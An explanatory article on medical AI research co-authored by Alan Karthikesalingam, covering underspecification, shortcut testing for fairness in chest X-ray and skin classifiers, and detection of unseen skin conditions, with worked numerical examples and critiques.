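# Alan Karthikesalingam's work on shortcut learning, out-of-distribution detection and fairness in medical AI

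## Who Karthikesalingam is and why average accuracy hides failures

Alan Karthikesalingam is a surgeon who became a medical AI researcher and is now a Principal Scientist and Director at Google DeepMind. According to Google Research's profile *Alan Karthikesalingam*, he studied neuroscience and medicine at Cambridge, trained as a surgeon in London and took a PhD in vascular surgery. He joined DeepMind's health research team in 2017 and Google Health in 2019, according to an older biography, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Alan Karthikesalingam*, which lists his interests as "AI safety, robustness and data-efficiency". In those years he worked largely on systems that read medical images, such as mammograms, eye scans and photographs of skin. He has since turned to language models, leading the work on Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions, and AMIE, which interviews patients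 and suggests diagnoses. He now leads the AI co-clinician and AI co-scientist projects.

Karthikesalingam's relevant papers date from 2020 to 2023, and all are team efforts. He is fifth of six authors on *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), and nineteenth of 21 on *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, by Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021). He is fifteenth of 40 on *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2022), but the fourth to thirty-ninth names are alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. He also co-wrote a 2020 paper on recognising unfamiliar inputs, led by Jim Winkens, and a 2022 paper on whether models stay fair when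 moved to new hospitals, led by Jessica Schrouff.

He is not the first author of any of these papers. In biomedical research, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has usually supervised it, while middle authors' contributions vary widely. So the methods and claims belong to the teams. Karthikesalingam put his name to the positions the papers take, but the author lists don't show that the ideas were his.

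Karthikesalingam spoke publicly about biased data on 20 October 2020, two and a half weeks before the underspecification preprint came out, in a conversation with the surgeon Ara Darzi at a convention of Britain's Royal Television Society (RTS). He said that repeatedly training systems on data collected in a biased way could make the biases "permanent" and might even strengthen them. The society's reporter also paraphrases him as saying that some medical AI had worked inconsistently for ethnic minorities in the US and Europe because the training data came largely from white people. In its biography of him, the RTS mentions that he was leading work on how machine learning can best promote AI safety. His remarks concerned bad data, but the papers also describe failures that remain after developers have dealt with the known faults in their data.

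### From an image to a diagnosis

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and gives out a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. It has two parts. The feature extractor, by far the larger, turns the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, the features. The prediction head is a small final layer that turns the features into a score for each diagnosis and the scores into probabilities. If *z* is the list of features, a typical head works out a score for diagnosis *k* as

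s_k = w_k · z + b_k

where the weights w_k and the constant b_k are numbers that the network has learned. It then converts the scores with a formula known as softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose a skin model has only three possible diagnoses, and it gives a photograph scores of 5 for eczema, 2 for acne and 1 for psoriasis. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung, a single probability is enough, and the developers choose a threshold above which the model flags the image.

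During training, an algorithm goes through labelled images and adjusts both parts so that the correct diagnosis gets a higher probability. Nobody specifies which features the extractor should compute, so it learns whatever helps predict the labels. Besides signs of disease, this can include the patient's apparent age or the look of images from a particular scanner.

The softmax formula always makes the probabilities add up to 100% over the diagnoses on the list. A rash that is none of the three but produces the same scores also gets a 93.6% probability of eczema.

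Developers test a model by setting aside part of their data before training, often about a tenth, and scoring the finished model on it. This held-out test set reveals whether the model has just memorised its training images. But the held-out cases come from the same clinics, cameras and mix of patients as the rest, so a good score is evidence only that the model works on similar cases. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was developed on (the source) and the data it is used on (the target), such as a new camera, an older population or a hospital where the disease is more common.

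### A good average over a bad subgroup

Two rates describe the mistakes of a yes-or-no model. The true positive rate is the share of patients with the disease that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease that it flags. Either rate can differ between groups of patients. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as age, sex or race, used to group patients when comparing a model's performance. Brown and colleagues take fairness to mean equal performance across these groups.

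Here is an invented test set of 1,000 patients, nine-tenths of them under 70.

| Group | With disease | Flagged correctly | Without disease | Flagged wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 (900) | 180 | 171 (95%) | 720 | 36 (5%) | 95% |
| 70 and over (100) | 40 | 22 (55%) | 60 | 15 (25%) | 67% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 220 | 193 (88%) | 780 | 51 (6.5%) | 92.2% |

The model is 92.2% accurate overall, but it misses nearly half of the older patients who are ill and raises a false alarm for a quarter of the older patients who are well. Older patients make up a tenth of the test set, so their accuracy has only a tenth of the weight in the average.

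Medical papers often report AUROC (also called AUC) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It has the advantage of not depending on the threshold, but it can hide failures in a subgroup even more thoroughly than accuracy does. The 220 ill and 780 well patients in the table form 171,600 pairs, and in only 2,400 of those are both patients 70 or over. A model could rank the younger patients perfectly and give every older patient a random score above all the healthy younger patients and below all the ill younger ones. It would be useless for telling ill older patients from well ones, but it would get only about 1,200 of the 171,600 pairs wrong, for an AUROC of 99.3%.

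Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal the failures of both these models, but only if someone had recorded the attribute and thought to check it. A competitor to the model in the table could also make 78 mistakes in 1,000, but with 70 in the younger group and 8 in the older, so that it is about 92% accurate for each. The two models have the same overall accuracy, so a developer who looks only at that figure has no reason to prefer one and may not know there was a choice.

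### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

The underspecification paper is about this sort of tie. D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" for the full procedure of training and validating a model, and they call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Developers also want the model to work with another camera, say, or for every skin type. But the pipeline ensures only a good test score, so whether a particular model has these other properties can come down to chance.

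The paper distinguishes this from an older explanation of why models fail in use, a structural mismatch between the training data and the place of deployment. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sickest patients in a training set all had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, which leaves a mark on the image. There is a structural mismatch if using the mark gives better test scores than using the lungs, because training will then push every model towards the mark, and they will all fail at a hospital with different machines. If the mark and the lungs predict the label equally well, the test score does not show which of them a model relies on. Some models from the pipeline will then work well at other hospitals and others badly, despite having the same test scores.

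To look for underspecification, the team trained the same network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. They then ran stress tests on the models to measure properties that the ordinary held-out set does not. If merely changing the seed alters a stress test's results, the pipeline has not determined the property being tested.

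The first demonstration in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) used everyday photographs rather than medical images. The team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a large photograph collection called ImageNet. The fifty copies performed practically the same on the ordinary test. When the photographs were altered with effects such as blur or pixelation, the scores for some kinds of damage varied by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary test. A model's result on one kind of damage did not reliably predict its result on another. A bigger network first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when the team varied the random seed only in the last stage of training, so more data and a larger model did not eliminate the problem.

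The team then tested two medical pipelines, both research precursors of clinical tools. One produced models that detect diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular oedema, two complications of diabetes that damage sight, in photographs of the back of the eye. The team stress-tested these models on images from a type of camera that had not been used in training. Their AUROC for retinopathy varied more from seed to seed on the new camera than one would expect from their results on the ordinary test. If a clinic used such a system with a new type of camera, its accuracy would therefore depend partly on which seed the developers had happened to use.

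The other pipeline produced models that recognise common skin conditions from photographs. The team compared their accuracy across skin types, which describe the skin's tone and its response to sunlight. Models trained with the same data and design but different seeds had similar overall accuracy, like the two invented models, but their accuracy within skin-type groups varied more. Laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from old photographs, so the labels are rough, and D'Amour and Heller acknowledge that some may be wrong.

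It is worth knowing how the team expressed these differences, because the unit can mislead. For each model they took the gap between its score on a stress test and the average score of all the models on that test, and divided it by the standard deviation of the models' scores on the ordinary test:

d_i = (a_i − ā) / σ_ordinary

The models score almost the same on the ordinary test, so σ_ordinary is small and d_i can be large even when the absolute gap is modest. If the ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a model that scores one point below average on the new camera is ten of those standard deviations below. That is strong evidence that performance on the ordinary test does not determine performance on the new camera. Whether one point matters to patients depends on the disease. Scores also vary more by chance in small groups, so one has to account for group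 size before attributing a gap to the seed.

The same problem appeared outside imaging. Models that predict acute kidney injury from health records differed in how much they relied on physiological signals, such as blood results, and on operational ones, which reflect a hospital's routines. Operational signals seem likely to transfer poorly, since routines differ between hospitals. In models that predict disease risk from a patient's genes, underspecification affected how well the predictions carried over to other populations. Language models also varied by seed in how much they relied on correlations between gender and occupation.

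Some of the seeds still produced models that did better than average on the new camera, and a developer who tests for this can pick those models. D'Amour and Heller therefore recommend that developers write down their stress tests for any model meant for real use before trying to improve the results, for instance with more varied training images or causal knowledge. Medicine already has a version of this called external validation, which means testing a model on data from elsewhere. Reporting guidelines for diagnostic and predictive studies have long included it. The seed experiments show that a pass applies only to the particular model tested, so a developer who retrains it, even on identical data, should probably test it again.

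The advice also leaves the hardest part, deciding what to test for, to the developer. A new camera is easy to think of, but the later papers turn three less obvious worries into tests. Brown and colleagues devised a procedure to find out whether a model does worse for some patients than for others because of a shortcut, which is a correlation in the training data that does not hold elsewhere. Roy and colleagues asked whether a classifier can detect that a rash comes from a disease it has never seen, instead of labelling it as one it knows. Schrouff and colleagues asked whether a model that is fair at the hospital where its developers checked it will still be fair at the next one.

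## Testing whether unfair performance comes from a shortcut

A developer who finds that a model does worse for older patients needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The model may be picking up each patient's age from the image and relying on it. This isn't always a mistake, since many diseases become more common with age. Similarly, breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Brown and colleagues point out that removing information about age, sex or skin tone may make a model worse at diagnosis. But a model that relies on it too heavily is likely to make more mistakes with atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer or dark-skinned people with melanoma.

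Earlier tests for shortcuts typically assumed that any influence of the attribute was spurious, which doesn't work for age. Brown and colleagues treat the attribute's influence on a model as the sum of two parts. One has a biological basis and may improve performance. The other is shortcut learning, which they redefine as an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable. Under this definition, even a real cause of disease can become a shortcut. For example, a model might give so much weight to a patient's age that it neglects more direct evidence in the image, which the team calls stereotyping.

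### Encoding an attribute and using it

Much of the worry about shortcuts comes from how easily networks extract personal characteristics from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally consider almost impossible, and got AUROCs of 91% to 99% on X-rays. In most cases a ninth of the image was enough. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 55%, so build doesn't explain the result. The team concluded that this ability creates an "enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging".

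The team had trained those networks to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues also took models trained only to detect disease, froze their feature extractors and trained a new head to predict race from the features. The new head could predict race too, even where race and disease were weakly correlated. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for eye and skin images also encode sensitive attributes.

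But even if a new head can extract race from the features, the disease head may not use it. Suppose a model has only two features and adds them to get its disease score. If older patients tend to have a higher first feature and a second feature that is lower by the same amount, a new head could estimate age from the difference between the two, but age wouldn't affect their sum or the diagnosis.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and support it with an experiment. They ran the frozen-feature test on a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs, which can't have learned anything about race from X-rays. It predicted race from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 77% to 79%, depending on the racial group, compared with 78% to 80% for a network trained to detect disease. A network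 with random weights reached 67% to 75%. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a model must encode an attribute to use it, but that encoding the attribute isn't sufficient evidence that the model uses it.

Gichoya and colleagues also write that the ability to predict race is not in itself the important issue. Both teams accept that encoding makes a shortcut possible, but they disagree about how much encoding alone should worry a developer.

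### How ShorT works

Brown and colleagues test for this with an experiment they call shortcut testing, or ShorT. They change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and check whether the model's unfairness changes too. If the encoding is incidental, changing it should have no consistent effect on fairness. The paper's contribution statement lists Karthikesalingam among the five people who designed the study and the five who worked on the text, but not among the three who implemented the method and ran the experiments.

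The procedure starts with a choice of fairness measure. One option, independence, requires the model's predictions not to vary with age. That makes little sense if the disease really is more common in older people, so the team chose separation, which requires only that the true and false positive rates not depend on age. To avoid dividing patients into arbitrary age bands, they fitted a logistic regression to the results for patients with the disease. It estimates the probability *p* that the model flags a patient of a given age:

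ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × age

If the slope β is zero, the true positive rate doesn't change with age. They fitted a second curve to patients without the disease, whose slope does the same job for the false positive rate. The separation score is the average size of the two slopes, ignoring their signs:

s = (|β_ill| + |β_well|) / 2

A score of 0 counts as fair, but a model that did badly for both the youngest and oldest patients could also score close to 0, because these curves can only rise or fall steadily.

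The scores look small because they are per year of age. The team converts them to the effect of an age difference of Δa years using e^(s·Δa). For s = 0.01 and a decade, this gives e^0.1 = 1.105, which they describe as a 10.5% change in performance.

That description is easy to misread because a logistic slope gives a change in the odds, p / (1 − p), rather than in *p* itself. Suppose a model catches 80% of ill patients at age 60, which is odds of 4 to 1, with a downward slope of 0.01 for ill patients. Dividing the odds by 1.105 gives 3.62 to 1 by age 70, so the model still catches about 78.4%. Treating the change in odds as a change in *p* is more accurate for rates near zero, where the two are almost equal. With an upward slope of 0.01, a false positive rate of 5% would rise to about 5.5% over the same ten years, close to a 10% increase.

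The next step is to measure encoding. The team used the same frozen-feature test as Gichoya and colleagues, with a new head that predicts age, and recorded its average error in years. A smaller error means stronger encoding. For chest X-rays, always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained from the start to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. An ordinary model for effusion (fluid around the lung) had an error of 11.9 years, so it encoded some information about age although nobody had trained it to.

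Then comes the intervention. The team attached a second head to the feature extractor, trained to predict age, and trained it together with the disease head. Training relies on gradients, which show how to adjust each weight to reduce an error. The team multiplied the age head's gradient by a factor λ before it reached the extractor. In simplified form, the extractor's weights θ then change at each step by

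Δθ = −η (∇L_disease + λ ∇L_age)

where L_disease and L_age are the errors of the two heads, ∇ marks their gradients and η is the step size. If λ is positive, the extractor learns features that help to predict age. If λ is zero, the age head has no influence and the result is an ordinary disease model. If λ is negative, the age head still learns to predict age as well as it can, but the extractor changes in the direction that makes this harder, and the features lose information about age. This last technique is known as gradient reversal. The team used 25 values of λ between −0.1 and +0.1 and trained five models with different random seeds for each, making 125 in all.

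Finally, they measured encoding and unfairness in every model and calculated the Spearman rank correlation, ρ, between the two. ρ is +1 if one always rises with the other, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. They left out models with an AUROC below 80%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Some cut-off is sensible, because a model that flagged patients at random would be useless but would count as perfectly fair.

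The sign of ρ that points to a shortcut depends on the measure of encoding. For age, the measure is an error, which rises as encoding weakens. If a shortcut is causing the unfairness, separation falls as the error rises, so ρ is negative. For race, the measure is the AUROC of the race predictions, which rises as encoding strengthens, so a shortcut gives a positive ρ.

### What the team found

The main experiment used a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, in which patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The team also made two altered versions of the training data. They made one age-biased by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and balanced the other by removing images so that the two groups' ages roughly matched.

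| Training data | Mean age with / without effusion | AUROC | Separation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 88.2% | 0.011 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Age-biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 90.1% | 0.040 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 88.3% | 0.002 | 0.116 (p = 0.218) |

The correlation is weak on the original data, strong on the biased data and not significant on the balanced data, as one would expect if ShorT detects shortcuts. Models trained on the biased data had the highest AUROC on test patients with the same bias, but did worse on the other test sets. Gradient reversal roughly halved the separation of the biased models and slightly reduced their accuracy. Balancing the data worked better, because it made the models fairer than those trained on the original data without lowering AUROC.

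These experiments also support Glocker and colleagues' side of the dispute about encoding, because a developer who measured only encoding could not have told the fairer models from the less fair ones. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally strongly, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 for models trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data. If a true positive rate started at 80% and fell with a slope equal to the separation score, then across a 40-year age difference it would drop to about 79% with the balanced figure and 46% with the biased one.

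The results were less consistent for two other findings, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and "abnormal" (any finding at all). Ordinary models for these were about as unfair as the effusion models, with separations of 0.016 and 0.010. On biased data, unfairness again depended on how strongly the models encoded age. But on the original data, Brown and colleagues report in their supplement that unfairness did not depend on age encoding for atelectasis, and that "abnormal" models that encoded age more strongly tended to be fairer. They suggest that those models may have been making too little use of age. So with unaltered data, ShorT detected an age shortcut for only one of the three findings, effusion, and removing age information from the "abnormal" model could well have made it less fair.

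For race, the team trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on the public CheXpert collection, where 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had the label. They measured unfairness with equalized odds, the version of separation for discrete groups, and found a correlation of 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so a developer could remove the race head from one of them and use it instead.

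This case fits the new definition of a shortcut best, because encoding race made the models less fair without making them more accurate. The effusion result on the original data is more debatable. There, weaker encoding of age made the models slightly fairer but less accurate, so whether age was a shortcut depends on what counts as a considerable improvement. We can't decide that from the correlation, because accuracy was used only to exclude models below 80%. The ordinary effusion model scored 88.2%, so a model could lose eight points and still be included.

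The team's last example was a skin model that chooses between 26 conditions and "other". When they looked at how well it recognised acne, varying how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness (ρ = −0.177, p = 0.0746), even though the other findings seemed to point to a shortcut. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, with separation between 0.058 and 0.076. A large age gap in the data therefore doesn't establish a shortcut, and the effusion result suggests that there can be one even when the gap is small.

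Brown and colleagues offer several other explanations for this kind of unfairness. A condition may look different or be harder to recognise in some groups, and the training data may contain too few examples. The diagnoses used as labels may be less reliable for some patients, or their images may be worse or more often missing. Removing age from the features would not solve any of these problems.

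The team reports an acne disparity of up to 53% per decade and a disparity of 47% for the biased effusion models. These figures look similar only because the team converted them differently. The effusion figure is e^0.384 − 1, while the acne figure is 1 − e^(−0.755). With the effusion formula, the acne figure would be 113%.

### How far to trust the test

Nobody knows for certain which medical models use shortcuts, so Brown and colleagues also tried ShorT on artificial images in which they controlled how strongly colour was related to the digit shown. Each image showed a handwritten digit with a small red or green square, and the model had to say whether the digit was below 5. When colour and digit were only weakly related, ShorT raised a false alarm in 3 of 50 trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. When they were strongly related, it detected the shortcut in all 50. These results are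 encouraging, but the test was easy, and weak shortcuts in real images are presumably harder to find.

In some of these simulations, changing only the random seed changed the encoding a great deal, as one would expect from underspecification. A developer therefore has to check that the intervention changes the encoding consistently and over a wide range, or the correlation will be unreliable. The acne experiment was not ideal in this respect, because many of the middle values of λ barely changed the encoding.

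Reliable fairness measurements also require demographic labels and enough patients in each group. CheXpert's public validation set included only nine people who identified as Black, so the team had to re-split the data before testing for a race shortcut. They also tested one attribute at a time and treated each disease as either present or absent. If older patients with a disease tend to have it more severely, a model could use a shortcut that these tests would miss.

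A significant result shows that a shortcut is present, but not how much harm it does. Significance also depends on how many models are trained. With 125 models, a correlation must be about 0.18 in size to pass the usual 5% threshold, but with 500, about 0.09 is enough. The acne correlation of −0.177 isn't much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the test's failure to find a shortcut for acne doesn't prove that there was none.

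ShorT also tests a way of training models rather than one finished model. Whoever runs it needs the training data and enough computing power to train the model many times, so a hospital that has bought a finished product probably couldn't use the test.

### Later evidence and newer tools

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the size of the effect. They note that Brown and colleagues did not compare shortcut sizes across attributes. They took general-purpose image networks, subtracted the part of the features that predicts an attribute through a simple linear formula, and checked how much worse the features became at detecting disease. The networks encoded sex with an AUROC of 94.2%, but removing it reduced disease detection performance by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing race,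 encoded at 83%, reduced performance by 0.15 points. Heart failure was less strongly encoded, at 77.4%, but removing it reduced performance by 1.8 points, the largest drop among the 24 characteristics tested. Removing race left the gap in accuracy between racial groups almost unchanged.

This seems to conflict with the cardiomegaly result, where weaker encoding of race went with better fairness. But Kim and colleagues edited the features of finished networks, while Brown and colleagues retrained the whole feature extractor. Even after the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict race from the edited features with an AUROC of 91%. The study therefore shows that these networks made little simple linear use of race, but more complicated use remains possible.

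*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a tool for finding where in an image a shortcut lies. OSCAR compares the model under test with two others, one trained to predict the sensitive attribute and one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data. It ranks regions of the image by how much they contribute to each model's prediction. If the same regions rank highly for the tested model and the attribute model, beyond what the balanced model would explain, that suggests a shortcut.

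In one experiment, the team trained an effusion model on 10,000 chest X-rays in which nearly all the women had effusion and nearly all the men did not. Agreement between the tested model and the sex model was about 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it fell towards zero as the team balanced the data. Encoding of sex barely changed, with an AUROC of 92.4% for the most biased model and 90.9% for the balanced one. OSCAR needs far fewer models than ShorT and can be used to examine an existing one. But it requires roughly aligned images, a balanced model for comparison and a reliable way to identify which regions matter. Its evidence is also less direct, because two models can rely on the same region for different reasons.

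OSCAR combines its results across the whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, a follow-up by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), sorts images into groups with similar patterns. They write that methods such as ShorT detect shortcuts but don't provide actionable information for reducing them. That seems a little harsh, since the cardiomegaly experiment produced fairer models as a by-product, though ShorT doesn't identify what in the image to fix.

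*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software package that combines more than 20 detectors and counts how many agree. The team tested 13 of them, and three always raised an alarm on artificial data with no shortcut in it. On CheXpert, between six and eight of the 13 flagged sex, depending on the network, but only three to five of the other ten did. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut signal as information about the attribute that remains in the features among patients with the same diagnosis. Brown and colleagues would call that encoding, and Cajas and colleagues caution that finding it doesn't necessarily mean a model relies on the attribute. The package seems more useful for deciding which attributes to investigate than for explaining why a model is unfair.

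Kim's team and Achara's both cite ShorT but did not run it, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. The evidence that it works therefore comes mainly from its developers. The skin images and the detailed code for the medical models are not public. However, both chest X-ray collections are, and ShorT's developers have published an outline of the code. Another group could repeat the effusion and cardiomegaly tests, but it would have to train 125 models for each.

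## Detecting skin conditions the classifier was never trained on

ShorT covers diseases that a model was trained to recognize. A model can pass its test and still fail on other diseases, because softmax divides 100% of the probability among the diagnoses the model was trained on, whatever the photograph shows. This would happen often in teledermatology, where dermatologists assess photographs remotely. Roy and colleagues report that 26 common conditions make up about 80% of such cases and hundreds of rare ones make up the rest. Many of the rare conditions have too few photographs for a network to learn them individually. A standard classifier trained only on the common conditions would label every rare case as one of them.

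The team wanted the model to abstain in these cases, giving no diagnosis so that the case could go to a clinician. They call a case an inlier if its condition is one of the 26 and an outlier if it isn't. Recognising outliers is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of identifying inputs unlike those a model has learned to classify.

### Near and far outliers

The more an outlier resembles the inliers, the harder it is to detect. In *Ask a Techspert* (Conroy, 2022), Abhijit Guha Roy, the paper's lead author, gave the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which can typically detect that a car is something else. The difference between two rashes can be much subtler. Researchers call the easy version of the problem far-OOD and the hard version near-OOD.

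Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that near-OOD is also the more common problem in practice, since a medical system will meet unusual combinations of diseases more often than a completely broken sensor. Karthikesalingam is ninth of the paper's 13 authors. The team proposed a measure of nearness called the confusion log probability (CLP). They train several classifiers on labelled examples of both the inliers and the outliers, show them new outlier images, and see how much probability they still give to the inlier classes:

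CLP = ln( mean over outlier images *x* of Σ_k c_k(x) )

Here c_k(x) is the probability of inlier class *k*, averaged over the classifiers. If the inlier probabilities sum to 2% on average, the CLP is ln 0.02, or −3.9. If they sum to 0.1%, it is −6.9. A value closer to zero means the outliers are nearer to the inliers.

In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) calculated this separately for each inlier class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The values ranged from −7.25 to −6.27 when the outliers were house numbers, and from −4.80 to −3.53 when they were photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

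Winkens and colleagues improved detection by making the network learn more than it needs for diagnosis. Ordinary training only requires a classifier to learn features that separate its classes. If colour alone distinguishes two diseases, the classifier may not learn texture, even if texture would reveal a third disease it wasn't trained on. In contrastive training, an algorithm makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give the copies similar features and other images different ones. The team then added ordinary training on labels and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class. An image far from the centre of every curve counts as an outlier. This method needs no outliers in training, and it helped most with near-OOD cases.

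Later results suggest that labels matter a great deal for this kind of detection. Keshtmand and colleagues used a similar detector but trained one network contrastively without labels. Its AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 90.8%, slightly better than an ordinary classifier's 89.1%. For CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC was 78.4%, compared with the classifier's 87.5%.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect near outliers to be hard to detect. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar data that always lie more than a fixed distance from the familiar data. There is no such guarantee if the two kinds of data don't overlap but can be arbitrarily close.

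### Training on some rare diseases to detect others

Roy and colleagues did use outliers in training. Their benchmark has 26 inlier conditions with at least 100 cases each and 199 outlier conditions, some with only one case. Guha Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, give the full breakdown:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
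| Inlier cases | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Outlier conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Outlier cases | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

All three sets contain the same inlier conditions, but each outlier condition appears in only one set. To do well on the test outliers, the model therefore has to learn something from the 68 outlier conditions in the training set that carries over to the 65 in the test set, rather than memorise particular rare diseases.

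The usual way to use such data is to add a "reject" class that contains all the training outliers. The skin model with the age gap in acne diagnosis had a class like this, called "other". But the outliers have little in common except being rare. The prediction head scores each class with a single set of weights, so one set has to fit 68 conditions that may look nothing alike.

Roy and colleagues instead gave each outlier condition in the training data its own class, making 94 classes in all. They estimate the probability that a case is an outlier, p(out), by adding up the probabilities of the 68 outlier classes. An unfamiliar disease won't match any of these classes exactly, but it may resemble several of them a little, and the small probabilities add up.

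They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Their hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss is

L = L_fine + λ L_coarse

The fine term is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct condition. The coarse term, which distinguishes only inliers from outliers, is −ln p(out) for an outlier and −ln(1 − p(out)) for an inlier. The number λ sets the weight of the coarse term.

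Suppose a hypothetical model has three inlier and three outlier classes. For one photograph, it gives the inliers probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 and the outliers 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The most likely class is an inlier, so a system that picked the top class would diagnose a common disease. But p(out), the sum of the outlier probabilities, is 0.45, a strong reason for caution.

If this is a training image and the correct class is the outlier with probability 0.20, the fine term is −ln 0.20 = 1.61 and the coarse term is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is about 1.69. If the model moved 0.10 of probability from one of the other outliers to an inlier, the fine term would not change, because the correct class would still have 0.20, but the coarse term would rise to −ln 0.35 = 1.05. The coarse term therefore penalises confusing a rare disease with a common one more than confusing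 it with another rare one.

Performance suffered when the team made λ, the weight on the coarse term, large. The coarse term does not reward the network for distinguishing eczema from psoriasis, so a large λ probably interferes with learning the individual conditions. Training on more outlier classes improved detection, as one would expect if new diseases are recognisable by their partial resemblance to known ones.

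### How well it detects outliers

Here AUROC measures how well the outlier score ranks outliers above inliers. The simplest baseline ignores the training outliers and treats a case as suspicious if its highest softmax probability is low. It reached an AUROC of 72.1%. Adding a reject class raised this to 75.6%, and the HOD loss raised it to 79.4%.

The last two figures are for a network that started from BiT-L, a model already trained on a very large collection of general photographs. Guha Roy and Ren also give results for three other starting points. Two of these are SimCLR, the contrastive method that Winkens and colleagues built on, and MICLe, a version of SimCLR for medical images.

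| Initial training | Reject class | HOD loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 77.0% | 2.3 |
| BiT-L | 75.6% | 79.4% | 3.8 |
| SimCLR | 75.2% | 77.2% | 2.0 |
| MICLe | 76.7% | 78.8% | 2.1 |

The HOD loss helped in all four comparisons, which is better evidence than one comparison. But the gain the lead authors highlight is the largest of the four, and the others are only a little over half as big. Contrastive training gave no clear advantage here, since MICLe did best with a reject class but BiT-L did best with the HOD loss.

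The best result, 83.0%, came from what the team calls a diverse ensemble. An ordinary ensemble averages several models with the same design and initial training. The diverse ensemble mixes models with different initial training and includes both the HOD loss and the reject class. Its models are more likely to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the average.

Even so, the ensemble would make many mistakes in a clinic. Its false positive rate was 61.4% at a true positive rate of 95%, but what this means for patients depends on which group counts as positive, which Roy and colleagues don't specify. Researchers use both conventions. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) treat inliers as positive when they report this measure in *MARVEL*, while Keshtmand and colleagues treat outliers as positive for at least one of their measures.

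Suppose 1,000 patients use the service and 200 of them have rare conditions. If outliers are the positive class, the ensemble catches 190 of the 200 but leaves 491 of the 800 patients with common conditions undiagnosed. If inliers are the positive class, it diagnoses 760 of the 800 but gives 123 of the 200 a diagnosis that must be wrong. Outliers are probably the positive class, because the score rises with p(out) and the team's cost analysis uses the share of outliers caught. Neither result would be good enough for a system working alone.

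The results for subgroups look better but are less certain. For high-risk conditions, where a wrong diagnosis could do the most harm, the AUROC was 89.2%. For medium-risk conditions, the paper gives two figures for the improvement, 3.5 points in a table and 2.5 in the text. For the darkest skin types, the AUROC was 94.3%, but from only 28 inliers and 18 outliers. If one outlier moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 5.6 points. This sample is too small to show that the method works better on dark skin, or even equally well.

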